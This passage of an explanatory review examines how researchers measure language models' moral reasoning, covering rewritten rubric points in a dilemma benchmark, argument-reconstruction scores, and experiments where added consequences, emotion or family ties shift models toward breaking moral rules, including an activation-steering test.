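| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |

Most of the models' advantage comes from points about practical wisdom, framing and uncertainty, such as presenting both sides fairly, connecting the reasoning to the conclusion and suggesting practical steps. These are useful criteria for an answer, but many are not facts about the dilemma, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a philosopher might not count them as moral considerations. The philosophers had slightly more extra points about consequences, and more about effects on someone's career or on institutions. Some models wrote much longer lists. GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 points per dilemma and the philosophers about 23, so GPT-5.4 had more chances to include a point the philosophers had not made.

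Some of the models' extra points were perceptive, though. In one dilemma, a journalist must decide whether to write an anniversary article about a band he has loved all his life, whose singer faces credible allegations. GPT-5.4's list included the possibility that being a fan had biased him, which the philosophers' list did not. The philosophers' list included the possibilities that another journalist might write the article anyway and that the rest of the band might be blameless. Both lists show attention to the details of the case, and each missed something important.

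### Rewriting the lists

Chiu and colleagues had told the experts to write points that most good answers would include, not points specific to one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar argue that the experts often ignored this instruction. In one dilemma, someone hesitates to take medication their therapist recommended. One point on its list requires the answer to explain that refusing would leave the therapist without a clear way forward, which an excellent answer could easily omit.

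They had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 points for this fault and rewrite any that had it, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. The point about the therapist now requires an answer to address the practical implications of declining medication. The rewriting changed 44% of the points and raised scores by 18.4 percentage points on average, to 89.3%. Almost all of the improvement came from the rewritten points. On those, the scores of the five models they examined more closely rose from 52–59% to 94–97%, while their scores on the unchanged points hardly changed.

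Zhu and Lazar are right that the original wording lowered the models' scores for no good reason. They also show this without rewriting anything, by finding pairs in which a philosopher and a model had made the same moral point about the same dilemma. In one dilemma, a student wants to take his German shepherd to college. The philosopher's version requires an answer to assess *honestly* whether a small dormitory room is a suitable and humane place for a large, active dog. The model's version requires an answer to consider the dog's welfare and whether it would be suited to dormitory or campus life. The same answer failed the philosopher's version and passed the model's. Across 5,181 such pairs, answers satisfied the philosophers' versions 81.4% of the time and the models' versions 89.4% of the time.

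But the rewriting may also have removed what made the test difficult. Afterwards, Gemma 3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, scored 89.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%. A test that can't distinguish these two models is probably too easy to tell us much about either. A criterion about one particular consequence can be arbitrary, but it can also be something only a careful reader would notice. An answer can meet a general criterion such as "addresses the practical implications" by having a paragraph on the subject.

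The figure of 44% also depends on which model did the checking. Zhu and Lazar tried three AI judges on a sample of 100 dilemmas, and GPT-5.4 was the strictest. All three agreed in faulting only 24% of the philosophers' points and 6% of the points written by AI models. The lower figure for AI-written points might mean that the models followed the instructions better or that AI judges prefer the way AI models write. Since AI models wrote the new lists, judged the old ones, rewrote them and scored the answers, it would be worth having philosophers check a sample at each stage. Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas and say their results do not settle whether models judge for the right sort of reasons.

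Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, found a similar problem with a much smaller benchmark, which they designed to test whether models can reason from moral principles. They took arguments from three articles in an online encyclopedia of philosophy and had twelve models supply either a missing conclusion or the missing premises. The models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 out of 1. The score combines precision, the share of a model's suggestions that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that it suggests:

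score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The researchers told the models to list all the conclusions that followed, although only one counted as correct. A model that listed four conclusions, including the correct one, would have a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, for a score of 0.4. When the researchers told the models how many premises to give, Claude Opus 4.5's score on the questions asking for premises rose from 0.51 to 0.66. Under a single improved set of instructions, the average for five models rose from 0.51 to 0.58, so the format explains a good part of the low scores but not all.

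The same project also provides some support for the sceptic. When the researchers removed the encyclopedia passage and left only the premises, most scores hardly fell and some rose, so the models seem to have already known these famous arguments. Kierans and colleagues accept that reconstructing an argument does not show that a model can apply a theory to a new case, and they have no human scores for comparison.

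### Adding a reason to a dilemma

A model may notice a fact and still give it no weight in its verdict. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether models give facts weight by adding details to moral dilemmas and checking whether the model's choice changed. In each dilemma, one of two actions breaks a common moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. GPT-4o wrote up to three new versions of each dilemma. One version spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, such as preventing a greater loss of life. Another described the suffering vividly, with details such as terrified screams. A third replaced strangers with people close to the person deciding, so that the hostages became "your family".

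They gave 302 dilemmas and their new versions to 22 models, with 60 runs of each version. The runs used three question formats and both orders of the options, which should cancel out much of the kind of bias that Oh and Demberg found. For each dilemma they calculated

shift = P(breaks the rule, new version) − P(breaks the rule, original)

Nearly every model became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, spelling out consequences had the largest effect, followed by emotion and then relationships.

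Sauter and Schirmer treat all three additions as morally relevant, but it isn't clear that every shift is a response to reasons. New information about consequences is a reason. If the added clause tells the model that the gang will go on to kill other people, more lives are at stake, and a good judge should be readier to accept killing the leader. But the researchers tried to make the outcomes more explicit without changing them. When the original dilemma already makes clear that the hostages will die, a clause about preventing loss of life adds almost no information, and a model that changes its choice is responding to emphasis.

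The emotional versions are even less likely to contain a reason to change one's judgment. Anyone who knows that people are being held hostage should already know that they are terrified. People often need a vivid description to appreciate what that is like, but a judge who had already taken the hostages' fear into account would have no reason to change her mind when she read about the screams.

People with different moral views disagree about whether the family relationship is a reason, just as they disagree about whether it matters that the car Ruth borrowed belongs to her brother. The role of the person deciding matters too. If she is a police officer and the hostages are her family, that might be a reason to hand the case to a colleague.

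The researchers also put 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people. Relationships shifted people's choices by 12.2 points, emotion by 10.5 and consequences by 8.3, which is a different order from the models'. A model that simply copied people's reactions should also have been swayed most by relationships. This is slight evidence that the models were doing something other than imitating how people react, though the survey was small and the differences between the three figures may be due to chance.

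The larger problem is that every addition favoured breaking the rule. A model that became a little more permissive whenever someone added a sentence in favour of an action would get the same results as one that weighed the sentence. In terms of the two rates, the experiment included cases in which a verdict might rightly change but none in which it should stay the same, and Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test irrelevant changes. To tell the two kinds of model apart, they would need one version that adds an irrelevant detail of similar length, such as the colour of the building, and another that weakens the case for killing the leader, such as news that the police expect to free everyone within the hour. A model that weighs reasons should ignore the colour and become less willing to kill after the news.

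Sauter and Schirmer linked an addition to a model's internal activity and its choice, which the study of moral foundations by Yu and colleagues did not do. They recorded the activity of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed the original and new versions of each dilemma, and averaged the differences to get a direction for each kind of addition. They then subtracted the direction while the model processed new versions of 32 dilemmas not used to calculate it. The shift towards breaking the rule disappeared, and it grew when they added the direction instead. So the additions seem to have changed something inside the model that changed its choice.

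It is harder to tell what the direction represents. The researchers gave the most weight to dilemmas in which the addition had made the model more willing to break the rule, so the direction may partly represent willingness to break rules rather than danger to one's family. They could test this with dilemmas in which a family tie is a reason to *follow* the rule, as when Ruth has promised the car to her brother rather than to an acquaintance. If the direction represents family ties, adding it should make the model more likely to tell her to drive home.
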